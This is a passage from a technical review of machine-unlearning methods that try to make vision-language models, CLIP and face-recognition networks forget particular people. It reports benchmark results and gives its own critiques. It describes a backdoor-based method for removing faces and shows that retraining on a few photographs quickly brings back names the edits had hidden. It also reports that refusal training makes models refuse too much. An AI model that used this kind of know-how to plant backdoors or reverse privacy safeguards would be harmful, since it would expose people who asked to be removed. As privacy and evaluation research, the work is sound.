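These results suggest that if Qwen3-VL-8B lost all knowledge of a celebrity, its face-matching accuracy on his pictures should fall from about 84% to about 66%, the level for strangers, and not to 25%. An edit that removed only the name could produce the same fall, because the model would no longer have a name to compare. Worse face matching is therefore not good evidence that the edit removed the visual information.

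Li and Shi (2026), in *Parametric Multimodal User Memory*, compared how well a vision-language model's image tokens and ArcFace, an encoder trained specifically on faces, identify people. They stored one photograph of each of 20 people, then searched for the closest match to another photograph taken at a different age. The match was the right person 54% of the time with image tokens and 81% with ArcFace, compared with 5% for guessing. Even a perfect edit could therefore leave the image tokens able to identify Halle Berry from a single stored photograph about half the time.

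Li and Shi also trained a linear probe on the model's hidden states to identify one particular person in a scene, and it was right only 25% of the time. A reference method that received the correct part of the picture scored 80%. The information was therefore in the picture, but the probe was reading the wrong place or was too simple to extract it. A probe could fail on an edited model for the same reason, so testers should first check that it works on the original model, and should try several layers.

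### Tests of whether CLIP learned a person

Testers can check whether CLIP has linked a face to a name without needing access to the model's activations. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* uses up to 30 photographs of a person, 1,000 candidate names and 21 caption templates. For each template, CLIP matches every photograph to a name, and the most frequent name becomes its answer. The person counts as known if the answer is right for at least one template.

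To measure the test's accuracy, the researchers trained CLIP models on 2.8 million captioned pictures, to which they had added pictures of 100 celebrities, and left out another 100 celebrities. With 75 pictures of each included celebrity, the test detected over 95% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of those left out. With ten pictures each, it detected about two in three. With a single picture each, it still detected 24.9% in one of the models, which matters for people with only a few photographs online.

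These models would also be ideal for the missing experiment on person neurons. The researchers trained and released 18 of them, including the RN50x4 design in which OpenAI found the Trump neuron. Someone could search for a celebrity's units in one of these models, remove them, and check whether the test still detects the celebrity more often than it flags the 100 people left out. These small models may not have developed person neurons, but since they clearly learned to name people, that would suggest a model can do so without such neurons.

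Webster and Furon (2025), in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, made the test harder and then removed the need to know the person's name. The original evaluation on a large web dataset had only eight people who were known to be absent from it, too few to measure false alarms. Webster and Furon used about 7,000 people who were in the training data and 1,000 who were not. With false alarms limited to 1% of the absent people, the original test detected 45% to 55% of those in the training data, depending on the model. Webster and Furon suspected that some of these detections came from guessing, because CLIP can choose the right name without recognising the person if only one name on the list fits their apparent ethnicity. They therefore expanded the list to about a million names from Wikipedia, which improved detection in three of the four models.

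To identify somebody whose name the tester doesn't know, the method counts how often CLIP picks each name across the templates. It accepts the most frequent name only if it is far enough ahead of the next:

f₁ / f₂ > τ

where f₁ and f₂ are the two highest frequencies and τ is a threshold. If "Halle Berry" wins 15 of 20 templates and the runner-up wins one, the ratio is 15, and the method gives her name. If they win eight and seven, the ratio is 1.1, and it gives no answer. With the threshold set so that 99.5% of the names it gave were right, the method identified 32.5% of the people in the most exposed model. The results varied enormously between models, and another large model gave up only 0.65% at the same precision but 38.6% when Webster and Furon accepted 95%.

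This version is useful after an edit because it does not assume that the right answer is "Halle Berry", so it also shows if CLIP now confidently calls her by another actress's name.

Webster and Furon also checked how much of the recognition came from the face. One model's developers had blurred faces in its training data to protect privacy, but the method still identified 36.3% of people at 95% precision. Cropping the pictures tightly to the face reduced this to 2.1%, and heavily blurring the face while keeping the rest of the picture reduced it to 0.25%. The model seems to have combined the face with things around it, such as hair. A test of an edit should therefore include both ordinary photographs and tight crops.

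### Retraining on a few photographs

Researchers can also test what an edited model still contains by briefly training it on pictures of the forgotten person and measuring how quickly recognition returns. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 editing methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*. They chose ten celebrities from VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs, and tried to make the model forget three of them: Alex Ferguson, Chris Christie and George Osborne. They used 500 pictures of each person and kept one fifth for testing.

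The table gives their main results before any retraining, converted from forgetting scores into accuracy. The open question asks for the person's name, and the yes/no question asks whether the picture shows a named person. In the "with background" column, the open question came with some general information about the person. The last column gives the average over four tests of general ability.

| Edit | Forgotten: open | Forgotten: yes/no | Forgotten: with background | Others: open | General ability |
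|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 98.0% | 89.7% | 81.1% | 59.9% |
| *Whole model* | | | | | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.6% |
| Gradient difference | 0.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 52.6% |
| NPO | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU | 46.0% | 76.7% | 79.3% | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| SatImp | 79.3% | 100.0% | 84.3% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.3% | 84.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 58.8% |
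| UNDIAL | 0.3% | 64.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 58.2% |
| WGA | 60.3% | 23.3% | 64.0% | 93.4% | 59.4% |
| *Image encoder* | | | | | |
| RAZOR | 6.0% | 93.0% | 15.0% | 40.3% | 58.8% |
| HFRU-SFT | 0.3% | 9.0% | 0.3% | 90.6% | 60.5% |
| HFRU | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 99.1% | 60.5% |
| *Selected weights* | | | | | |
| MMUnlearner | 0.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| SLUG | 4.3% | 88.7% | 32.7% | 21.3% | 26.3% |

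None of the eight methods that retrain the whole model worked. Five stopped the model from naming almost anyone, two left it naming the three men most of the time, and RMU, which uses representation misdirection, did about equally badly on the three men and other people. HFRU did best, but the researchers who ran the comparison also developed it.

The yes/no results are hard to trust because the right answer is always yes, as it was in Sun and colleagues' binding test. SLUG's 88.7% could come from a model that answers yes to everything, and HFRU's 4.0% from one that answers no whenever the question contains one of the three names.

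Background information raised SLUG's accuracy on the forgotten people from 4.3% to 32.7% and RMU's from 46.0% to 79.3%. Lin and colleagues see this as a sign that the edits had only suppressed the names. But the same kind of information also helped the unedited model, and it raised SLUG's accuracy on the other seven people from 21.3% to 57.9%. Part of the improvement may come from the information narrowing down the possible answers. Testing the same information with a picture of somebody else would show how large that part is.

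Lin and colleagues retrained the model on between 1% and 100% of the pictures of the three men, treating the original model's answers as correct. If 1% refers to the 1,200 training pictures, it is 12 photographs, about four of each man. The table gives accuracy on the open question.

| Edit | Who | No retraining | 1% | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | Forgotten | 4.3% | 87.0% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
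| | Others | 21.3% | 82.0% | 89.4% | 59.7% | 11.4% |
| RAZOR | Forgotten | 6.0% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| | Others | 40.3% | 82.7% | 86.0% | 20.6% | 0.9% |
| HFRU | Forgotten | 0.3% | 15.7% | 8.0% | 96.7% | 98.0% |
| | Others | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 47.0% | 6.6% |
| MMUnlearner | Forgotten | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 45.3% | 86.3% |
| | Others | 86.9% | 85.9% | 98.0% | 87.9% | 24.6% |
| Gradient ascent | Forgotten | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.7% | 86.0% |
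| | Others | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 34.6% | 1.4% |

Retraining on 1% of the data cut SLUG's forgetting score from 95.67% to 13.00%. The retrained model named the three men more accurately than the unedited model (87.0% against 77.3%), so the retraining must have added something new as well as restoring the original ability.

The model's accuracy on the other seven people rose from 21.3% to 82.0%, about where it had been before the edit, even though the retraining pictures did not include any of them. A dozen pictures of three other men can't have taught the model those seven names, so SLUG must have left that knowledge in place and blocked the model from using it. This makes it likely that the same was true of the three men.

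The two groups can recover by different amounts. After a model edited with UNDIAL was retrained on 1% of the data, accuracy on the seven others rose from 2.7% to 64.9%, but accuracy on the three men rose only from 0.3% to 14.7%, even though the retraining pictures were of them. UNDIAL's effect on those three seems to have been harder to reverse than the general damage.

With more retraining data, the model got worse at naming the other seven celebrities. It may have started to give everybody one of the three names in the retraining data, but the study doesn't report which wrong names it gave. Training on up to 1,000 pictures unrelated to the ten celebrities did not bring back any of the forgotten names.

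### Whether quick recovery shows that the knowledge was there

A model can learn a new face from a few labelled photographs, so quick recovery alone is weak evidence that the edited model retained information about the person. Interpreting the recovery speed requires knowing how fast a model never trained on that person would learn from the same photographs. Lin and colleagues did not include this control.

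In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested a text-only model, Llama-3.2-1B, on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They compared edited versions of the model with a version that had never seen the authors to be forgotten. They then retrained every version, either on other data only or on a mixture that included the forgotten authors. The scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the forgotten material the model can reproduce.

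| Model | Before retraining | After retraining on other data | After retraining on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the authors | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| Selective Pruning | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.237 |

The control hardly learned anything from the mixture, so almost all of the recovery after RMU must come from knowledge that was still in the model. The scores after retraining on other data are even stronger evidence, because that data contained nothing about the forgotten authors.

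Faces may behave differently from facts about authors. *UNO* (2025) also compared edited models with controls, in this case image generators retrained from scratch without the forgotten pictures. All the edited generators of celebrity faces recovered more than their controls, while all those of handwritten digits recovered less. These results come from a single run, but they suggest that each kind of data needs its own control.

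Nobody has a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that never saw Alex Ferguson. There are two reasonable substitutes:

- **Teach it strangers.** Train the edited model on a dozen pictures of three men whom the original model didn't know, and measure how quickly it learns their names. If it learns Ferguson's name much faster, the edit probably left something behind. The strangers should be about as easy to tell apart as the three celebrities.
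- **Test what the retraining left out.** Retrain the model on Ferguson and Christie, and then show it George Osborne. If it names him, the name must have come from the model, because it was not in the retraining data.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used the second approach on a text model that had forgotten five topics. After 1,000 steps of retraining on two of them, the model answered only nine of 60 questions about the other three. This suggests that the unlearning method had removed most of the knowledge, or at least that retraining on some topics did not bring back knowledge of the others.

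The choice of held-out question matters when the concept is a person. If a model is retrained to identify Halle Berry's face and can then name her films, that doesn't show that the edit left the link between her face and her films intact, because the model could be retrieving the films from her name, as it would for a typed question.

Slow recovery doesn't prove removal either. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that text models recover little when the edit has wrecked their general behaviour. This probably explains why the model edited with gradient ascent looks so resistant in Lin and colleagues' results, since it could no longer name any of the ten celebrities. MMUnlearner's resistance is more impressive because the edited model still named the seven celebrities it wasn't meant to forget 86.9% of the time.

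Lin and colleagues also left out neuron pruning. They classified MANU and MIP-Editor as interventions made while the model runs, which would leave no changed model to retrain. But pruning changes the weights, so a pruned model could be retrained and tested. In at least some set-ups, pruning also has an effect that retraining might reverse. Unlike the three groups that found almost no effect from MANU, Ko and colleagues found that it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of correct answers from 72.0% to 50.0% for the people to forget, and from 71.1% to 62.9% for others.

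The closest evidence is in Chen and colleagues' table, which includes Selective Pruning, a method that removes whole units. After retraining, the pruned model recovered much less than the RMU model, but still far more than the control. Pruning also reduced the model's general usefulness to 0.486, compared with 0.596 for the control. In the larger Llama-3.2-3B, recovery after pruning was greater, from 0.187 to 0.443.

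How fast a pruned model recovers could depend on which of a unit's weights the editor sets to zero. Suppose a unit has incoming weights a and outgoing weights w, and the editor sets only w to zero. The unit no longer affects the answer, but it still responds to Halle Berry's photographs, so retraining on those photographs can quickly restore w. If the editor sets both a and w to zero, along with any bias, the unit's activation is zero for every image. The gradient for w is proportional to that activation and the gradient for a is proportional to w, so both gradients are zero and ordinary retraining cannot restore the unit. Any recovery would then have to come from the rest of the network. Comparing its speed with how quickly the model learns to recognise a person who wasn't in its training data would show how much information about her the other units still held.

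## Interventions broader than a unit, and their effect on other people

If a model spreads a person's identity over many units, an edit has to change more than a single unit. Researchers have tried changing features from a sparse autoencoder, directions in a language model's activations, and the whole image encoder. A broader change is more likely to affect the information the model stores about the target, but also more likely to affect its recognition of other people, because an encoder represents different faces using much of the same information.

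### Suppressing features

Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *SAUCE*, suppress a concept in the image encoder while the model runs. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the second-to-last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B's encoder, with about 65,500 features, 64 for every number in the layer's vectors. To choose the features for a concept, they compare pictures that contain it with pictures that don't:

score = (feature's share of all activation with the concept) − (its share without the concept)

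They multiply the highest-scoring features by −0.5, and the decoder turns the result back into a vector for the next layer.

In LLaVA, the edit kept the targeted object or sport out of 86.3% of descriptions of test pictures that showed it. When asked directly whether the picture contained the object or sport, the model wrongly said no 91.5% of the time. It still recognised other concepts of the same kind 90.6% of the time. The edit worked slightly better in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on all three measures. It also mostly still worked when the questions were translated into Chinese.

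The 60 concepts were objects, sports, colours, emotions and materials, so nobody knows yet whether the method can isolate one face. The researchers trained the autoencoder on ImageNet, so it probably has no feature for a particular actress. After the edit for "bird", LLaVA described a small bird with a red head as a large red and black cat. A similar edit for Halle Berry might make the model call her by another actress's name, and a test that counted only correct names would treat this as successful removal.

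Multiplying by −0.5 doesn't remove the concept from the activations either. A feature that was 4 on pictures of birds and 0 on other pictures becomes −2 on the birds and stays 0 on the rest, and a new probe could still use the difference to detect birds. SAUCE therefore shows that a model can stop mentioning something in its answers to two kinds of question while its activations still contain information about it.

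The autoencoder could also cause some unintended forgetting. The next layer receives only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so any facial detail missing from it is lost for everyone. Running the model with the autoencoder in place and no features changed would show how much of the effect comes from this loss.

### Steering away from recognition

When asked how old somebody is, a vision-language model sometimes recognises the person and answers from memory. Shown a picture of Will Smith at 32, Gemma 3 estimated his age as 50, close to his age when its training data ended. In *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026) call this the identity shortcut. They tried to prevent it by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs.

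They recorded the activations at the last token of the question, in the first half of the language model's layers. They averaged these over pictures of people the model could name (t_known) and over pictures of people it could not (t_unknown). For a new picture with activations t, the steered model uses

t + 3(t_unknown − t_known)

The factor of 3 was chosen by hand, using a separate set of pictures. Steering lowered the error in the age estimates by 10.8% on average. The table gives the mean error in years, and its last column shows how often a model's activations on FG-Net looked like those for somebody it recognised.

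| Model | Celebrities (AgeDB) | Other people (FG-Net) | Apparent recognition on FG-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.21 → 8.93 | 7.06 → 7.13 | 6.98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8.94 → 7.78 | 9.03 → 7.02 | 0.58% |
| Gemma 3 | 8.48 → 8.01 | 8.36 → 6.24 | 0.00% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 13.52 → 10.72 | 8.80 → 7.17 | 1.16% |
| Gemma 4 | 6.50 → 6.73 | 5.23 → 5.08 | 1.16% |

Steering probably changes how the models estimate age in general, not only whether they recognise somebody. If it helped only by preventing recognition, it should help most where models recognise somebody, but the largest improvement, 25.4%, was for Gemma 3 on FG-Net, where its activations never looked like those for a recognised person. LLaVA had the highest rate of apparent recognition on FG-Net and got slightly worse. However, Imgrund and colleagues found that on AgeDB steering helped more with people whom a model had identified correctly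 than with those it had misidentified, which fits their explanation that it works by preventing recognition. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would be a useful control.

The study measured errors in age, so it doesn't show whether a steered model can still name Will Smith. The vector is also the same for everyone, so it cannot make a model forget only one person. The vector might suit a developer who wants an assistant to ignore identity when answering certain questions.

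### Mapping a face to the average face

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model respond in a fixed way to a trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2023) uses them to remove people from CLIP. The trigger is the person's face, and the response is the average of CLIP's vectors for many celebrities' faces.

They start with two copies of the image encoder and retrain one of them. About 30 pictures of the person are enough. The program pastes the face into ordinary photographs at random positions, so that the encoder learns to respond to the face whatever else is in the picture. Training minimises

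loss = −S_ordinary − α·S_person + β·(change in the weights)

S_ordinary is the average similarity between the two copies' vectors for ordinary pictures, which should stay high. S_person is the average similarity between the retrained copy's vectors for the person and the average face. The last term discourages large changes to the weights.

The researchers tested the result with the method from *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, on pictures not used in the retraining. After they had removed one or two people, the test never produced the right name, but it did so more often as they removed more people at once. With 64 people removed, CLIP's accuracy at naming celebrities in the FaceScrub collection fell from 53.98% to 0.24%, and Hintersdorf and colleagues suspect that the encoder had unlearned faces in general. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of everyday things, fell from 68.73%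 to 43.99%.

Removing names from the text encoder was much easier. After the researchers mapped 64 names to the word "human", the test found none of them, and accuracy on FaceScrub was still 52.71%. One reason may be that a name is always spelled the same way, whereas a face varies with angle, lighting and age. CLIP's vectors for different faces are also closer together (average similarity 0.48) than its vectors for captions containing different names (0.30), which makes it harder to move one face's vector without moving those near it. But the edit to the text encoder applies only to the exact name, so the researchers expect that "Terminator" could still lead to Arnold Schwarzenegger.

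Mapping a face to a fixed point has the unwanted effect of making photographs of the same person easier to match. If the edit worked perfectly, CLIP could no longer connect Halle Berry's face with her name, but every photograph of her would produce the same vector, so any two would match exactly. Photographs of other people on the removal list would also produce that vector, so it would not distinguish her from them.

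### AIM: retraining the encoder towards a refusal

As a pilot for an unlearning method, AIM, Lee and colleagues added a fixed pattern to photographs to make models refuse questions about identity. With the pattern, LLaVA refused only 10% of the questions about visible things and Qwen3-VL refused none. But only 63.3% of LLaVA's answers to these questions kept their meaning, compared with 85.2% of Qwen3-VL's.

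AIM builds the pattern's effect into the image encoder in two stages:

1. It freezes the model and learns one pattern, T, for all the photographs of the people to forget. Training rewards replies like "I don't know", keeps the pattern faint, and makes it shift the features of every photograph in a similar direction.
2. It retrains the image encoder until each original photograph V produces the features that V + T produced before.

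The second stage has to protect people whose photographs AIM doesn't have. A deletion request may arrive long after the developer has discarded the training pictures. AIM therefore adjusts the encoder's weights by

change in weights = −η F⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the mismatch between the current and the intended features, η sets the size of the step, and F measures how sensitive other people's features are to each weight. In practice, AIM divides each weight's step by that weight's sensitivity, after adding a constant so that it never divides by almost zero. A weight that matters a lot to other people therefore moves less.

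F is a form of Fisher information. AIM computes it for everybody just after fine-tuning, while the photographs are still available, and stores only the total. When someone asks for people to be forgotten, AIM subtracts their part of the total. So the method can't be applied directly to a model if nobody stored this total.

The table gives accuracy on four-option questions from MLLMU-Bench, before and after AIM.

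| Model | Share to forget | Forgotten people | Other invented people | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5% | 39.2% → 35.2% | 39.0% → 38.1% | 52.4% → 51.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10% | 43.2% → 39.2% | 38.6% → 38.5% | 52.3% → 51.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5% | 68.0% → 53.6% | 69.0% → 66.4% | 74.4% → 74.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10% | 71.2% → 62.4% | 68.7% → 65.7% | 74.4% → 76.4% |

AIM preserved recognition of other people, but it only slightly reduced recognition of the people it targeted. Qwen3-VL still scored more than 50% on those people, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

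The effect was larger on ReMem, a benchmark of invented people designed so that the model learns them thoroughly before anyone tries to remove them. The next table compares AIM with MANU, the unit-pruning method, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. An answer counts as right if it contains the correct keywords.

| Share to forget | Model | Forgotten: original pictures | Forgotten: new pictures and wording | Others |
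|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Unedited | 93.3% | 92.9% | 100.0% |
| | AIM | 30.0% | 45.2% | 76.7% |
| | MANU | 20.0% | 23.8% | 96.9% |
| 10% | Unedited | 91.7% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| | AIM | 38.3% | 35.1% | 78.8% |
| | MANU | 20.0% | 25.6% | 98.4% |
| 15% | Unedited | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| | AIM | 51.1% | 48.0% | 72.5% |
| | MANU | 72.2% | 75.4% | 99.0% |

Pruning units was clearly better than retraining the encoder in the first two cases, although MANU had the advantage of using pictures of the people to keep. On MLLMU-Bench, with 5% to forget, the same researchers found that MANU didn't lower LLaVA's accuracy on the forgotten people (39.2% before and 40.8% after). How well unit pruning works seems to depend heavily on how the model learned about the people, which may partly explain why groups have reported such different results for MANU. However, the results come from a single run,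 and the samples are small. Every score for the original pictures in the 5% case is a multiple of one in 30, so there were probably only 30 questions, and AIM's 30.0% and MANU's 20.0% would differ by three answers.

ReMem's exposure score measures how much of the right answer remains in the probabilities the model assigns to words, even if it writes something else. AIM lowered this score only from 56.9 to 54.4 in the 5% case, while MANU lowered it to 40.4 and MMUnlearner to 36.4. Lee and colleagues attribute AIM's high score to the Fisher constraint, which limits the size of each step. AIM seems to have changed the model's written answers much more than the information stored in it.

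AIM trains the model to refuse questions about a forgotten person, but in the published examples the edited model mistakes one person for another instead. Asked about the job of Kenji Tanaka, a forgotten man, it replied that Akira Kimura was a café server. It made the same kind of mistake about Amira Hassan, whom it was supposed to remember. She had a doctorate, but the model called her Isabella Rodriguez and said she was a high school graduate. The method worked about as well when the refusals in its first stage were replaced with blank text, so the refusals seem to matter mainly as a consistent direction in which to push the features.

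AIM preserved ordinary vision well. After AIM, 82.7% of LLaVA's answers about visible things in photographs of the forgotten people kept their meaning, compared with 33.3% after MMUnlearner. Like other edits to the image encoder alone, AIM leaves answers to text-only questions unchanged.

The separation between identity and perception that inspired AIM may not exist for real celebrities. Lee and colleagues compared LLaVA before and after fine-tuning on the invented people. The cosine between the main axis of variation in its last layer and the difference between identity and perception questions rose from 0.65 to 0.985. When they ran the fine-tuned model on photographs of people it had never seen, identity questions no longer clustered strongly by person. The clusters therefore formed through fine-tuning, not just because several questions were about the same photograph. A model that learned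 about Halle Berry from scattered web pages may organise that information differently, and the researchers used celebrities only to check for side effects.

### Making two photographs stop matching

Many face-recognition systems turn each photograph into a vector and declare a match if the similarity between two vectors is above a threshold, without ever producing a name. In *Damnatio Memoriae*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) tried to make such a network unable to match photographs of chosen people. Deleting those people's pictures and retraining would not achieve this, because a good network can match photographs of people it was not trained on. They demonstrated this by training a network on 100,000 people and choosing the 1,000 or 5,000 to forget from outside that group.

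They distinguish weak from strong forgetting. Weak forgetting brings the similarity between two photographs of the person below the threshold for a match. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, unrelated people usually score around 0, and photographs of the forgotten person now score 0.2 with one another. The system no longer reports a match, but anyone who can see the scores may notice that 0.2 is unusually high. Strong forgetting makes the scores look like those for unrelated people.

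To achieve strong forgetting, the most successful method gives every photograph its own target. Before training, a program picks a set of target vectors Uᵢ that are nearly at right angles to one another and to the vectors the network uses for other people. It then retrains the network to minimise

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − f(xᵢ) · Uᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the network's vector for photograph i, and N is the number of photographs. An additional term preserves recognition of the original 100,000 people. Two photographs of the same woman end up about as far apart as photographs of two different women, whereas the backdoor defence would place them on top of each other.

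The researchers kept only one picture from each burst or video clip, because two almost identical pictures necessarily produce similar vectors, and trying to separate them only destabilises the training. If their pixels differ by a distance ε and the network can stretch distances by at most a factor L, the cosine between the vectors is at least 1 − L²ε²/2. With Lε = 0.2, this lower bound is 0.98.

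Öztürk and colleagues used 80% of each person's remaining pictures for the edit and the other 20% to test it. All the methods that acted directly on the arrangement of the vectors made the forgotten people nearly unidentifiable. Only the method with fixed targets achieved strong forgetting, and they claim this only for comparisons that include at least one picture used in the edit. Their claim covers comparing a new surveillance photograph with an old passport photograph that was used in the edit, but not comparing two new photographs.

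This is the only method here that directly targets face matching. It aims to do more than remove knowledge of a person, because a network that has never seen a woman can usually match her photographs, and the edited network should fail to. If two photographs known to show the same woman unexpectedly fail to match, that suggests she is on the list of people whose photographs the network was edited not to match. The experiments used networks that only recognise faces, so it remains open whether the same change would work in an image encoder that must also describe the rest of the picture.

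### People who resemble the target or are linked to them

Any edit to a shared encoder can also affect similar faces. In AIM's second stage, without the Fisher constraint, the gradients for the forgotten people and for everyone else pointed in partly opposite directions, especially in the later layers. A step that helped the model forget the first group therefore tended to distort the features of everyone else. Lee and colleagues found that using MMUnlearner to remove 5% of the invented people lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the others from 69.0% to 60.0%, even though the method could use pictures of them during the edit.

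Averages over a retain set can hide the worst effects on other people. Suppose the retain set contains 475 people, ten of whom look like the target. If the edit makes the model forget those ten as thoroughly as it forgets the target, but nobody else in the set, the share of people it recognises falls by only about two percentage points, which would count as a small side effect.

Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, studied this problem in Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of their examples is removing Barack Obama and checking what happens to Joe Biden. The two men look quite different, but they share a profession, a party and many news stories, so captions about them have much in common. Their method trains a sparse autoencoder on the generator's text encoder and finds a direction that separates prompts naming the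 target from all other prompts. For each token, it measures how far the features z lie along this direction d, relative to the average m for other prompts, and removes that amount:

a = max((z − m) · d, 0)

new z = z − s·a·d

The strength s is between 0 and 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a token has a component of 5 in a prompt about Obama, 1 in one about Biden, and −1 in one about a footballer. Subtracting a fixed 5 from each would give 0, −4 and −6, which pushes the last two far from anything the generator normally receives. Removing the measured amount at full strength (s = 1) gives 0, 0 and −1. The footballer's token is unchanged and Biden's changes only slightly, though it loses whatever it shared with Obama's along this direction. Shivam and colleagues acknowledge that the formula alone doesn't guarantee that neighbouring people are preserved.

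They tested eight targets using 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities, and report that their method balanced removing the target and preserving related people better than six other methods did. They compared pictures with CLIP and used ArcFace, the face-recognition encoder, to check whether the faces of related people had changed. The method works on typed prompts, so it prevents a generator from drawing Obama but doesn't directly show whether a model would still recognise him in a photograph.

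The evaluation would transfer well to recognition, though. For an edit aimed at Halle Berry, testers could use ArcFace to find the retained people whose faces are most similar to hers, list her co-stars and other associates as a second group, and report results for each group. An edit that moves face vectors may do more to impair recognition of lookalikes, while switching off a unit like the Trump neuron, which also responds to Mike Pence, could impair recognition of associates who look nothing like the target.

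People who aren't famous can be affected too. Imgrund and colleagues collected pictures from videos newer than the models' training data. For 17.7% of the pictures, Qwen 3.5's activations resembled those for people it recognised, even though it should not have known the people shown. An edit aimed at Halle Berry could also affect a woman whom the model mistakes for her, for example by making the model refuse to answer or give the wrong celebrity's name.

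### Refusal training and output filters

A developer who only wants a model to stop saying a name may not need to change how it represents faces. Preference optimisation, one way to train refusals, trains a model to give a reply such as "I can't identify this person" instead of the right answer. The model can still recognise the face internally, so this achieves at best the weakest of the three results unless the refusals also hold up against every other way of asking.

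Training a model to refuse can make it refuse too much. Li and colleagues found that preference optimisation, which they compared with SAUCE, often made the model decline to describe the picture. In LLaVA, preference optimisation kept objects and sports out of 74.6% of descriptions, less often than SAUCE did, and the model still recognised 84.7% of related concepts. For a person, the equivalent would be a model that won't describe a crowded film premiere because Halle Berry is in one corner, so everyone else in the picture goes undescribed too. AIM's pilot pattern suggests that refusals can be much more selective, at least for people learned through fine-tuning.

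An output filter checks a model's replies for forbidden names without changing the model. It takes little compute, it doesn't damage the recognition of lookalikes, and the developer can add or remove a name in seconds. Hintersdorf and colleagues object that the developer would have to distribute the list of names with the model, which would reveal who had asked for removal. This is a serious problem for models that people download, and those users could also delete the filter. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the list private.

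A filter for "Halle Berry" would miss "the actress who played Catwoman". It could also wrongly block the name when it came from a caption in the picture or a typed question about her films. To avoid this, the filter would need information about how the model arrived at the name.

Recognition can also influence answers that contain no name, so hiding names isn't enough to stop an assistant from using someone's identity. For example, a name filter wouldn't prevent Gemma 3 from saying that a 32-year-old Will Smith is 50. Imgrund and colleagues found that telling models to ignore what they knew about the person didn't help.

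If the main concern is that the model will name people, a general rule against identifying anyone from their face may work better than a list of protected people. The rule protects strangers as well as celebrities, needs no photographs, and doesn't reveal who asked for protection. The developer can still let the assistant read a name badge or answer typed questions about public figures. But the rule offers no protection once others have the weights and can retrain the model to name people.
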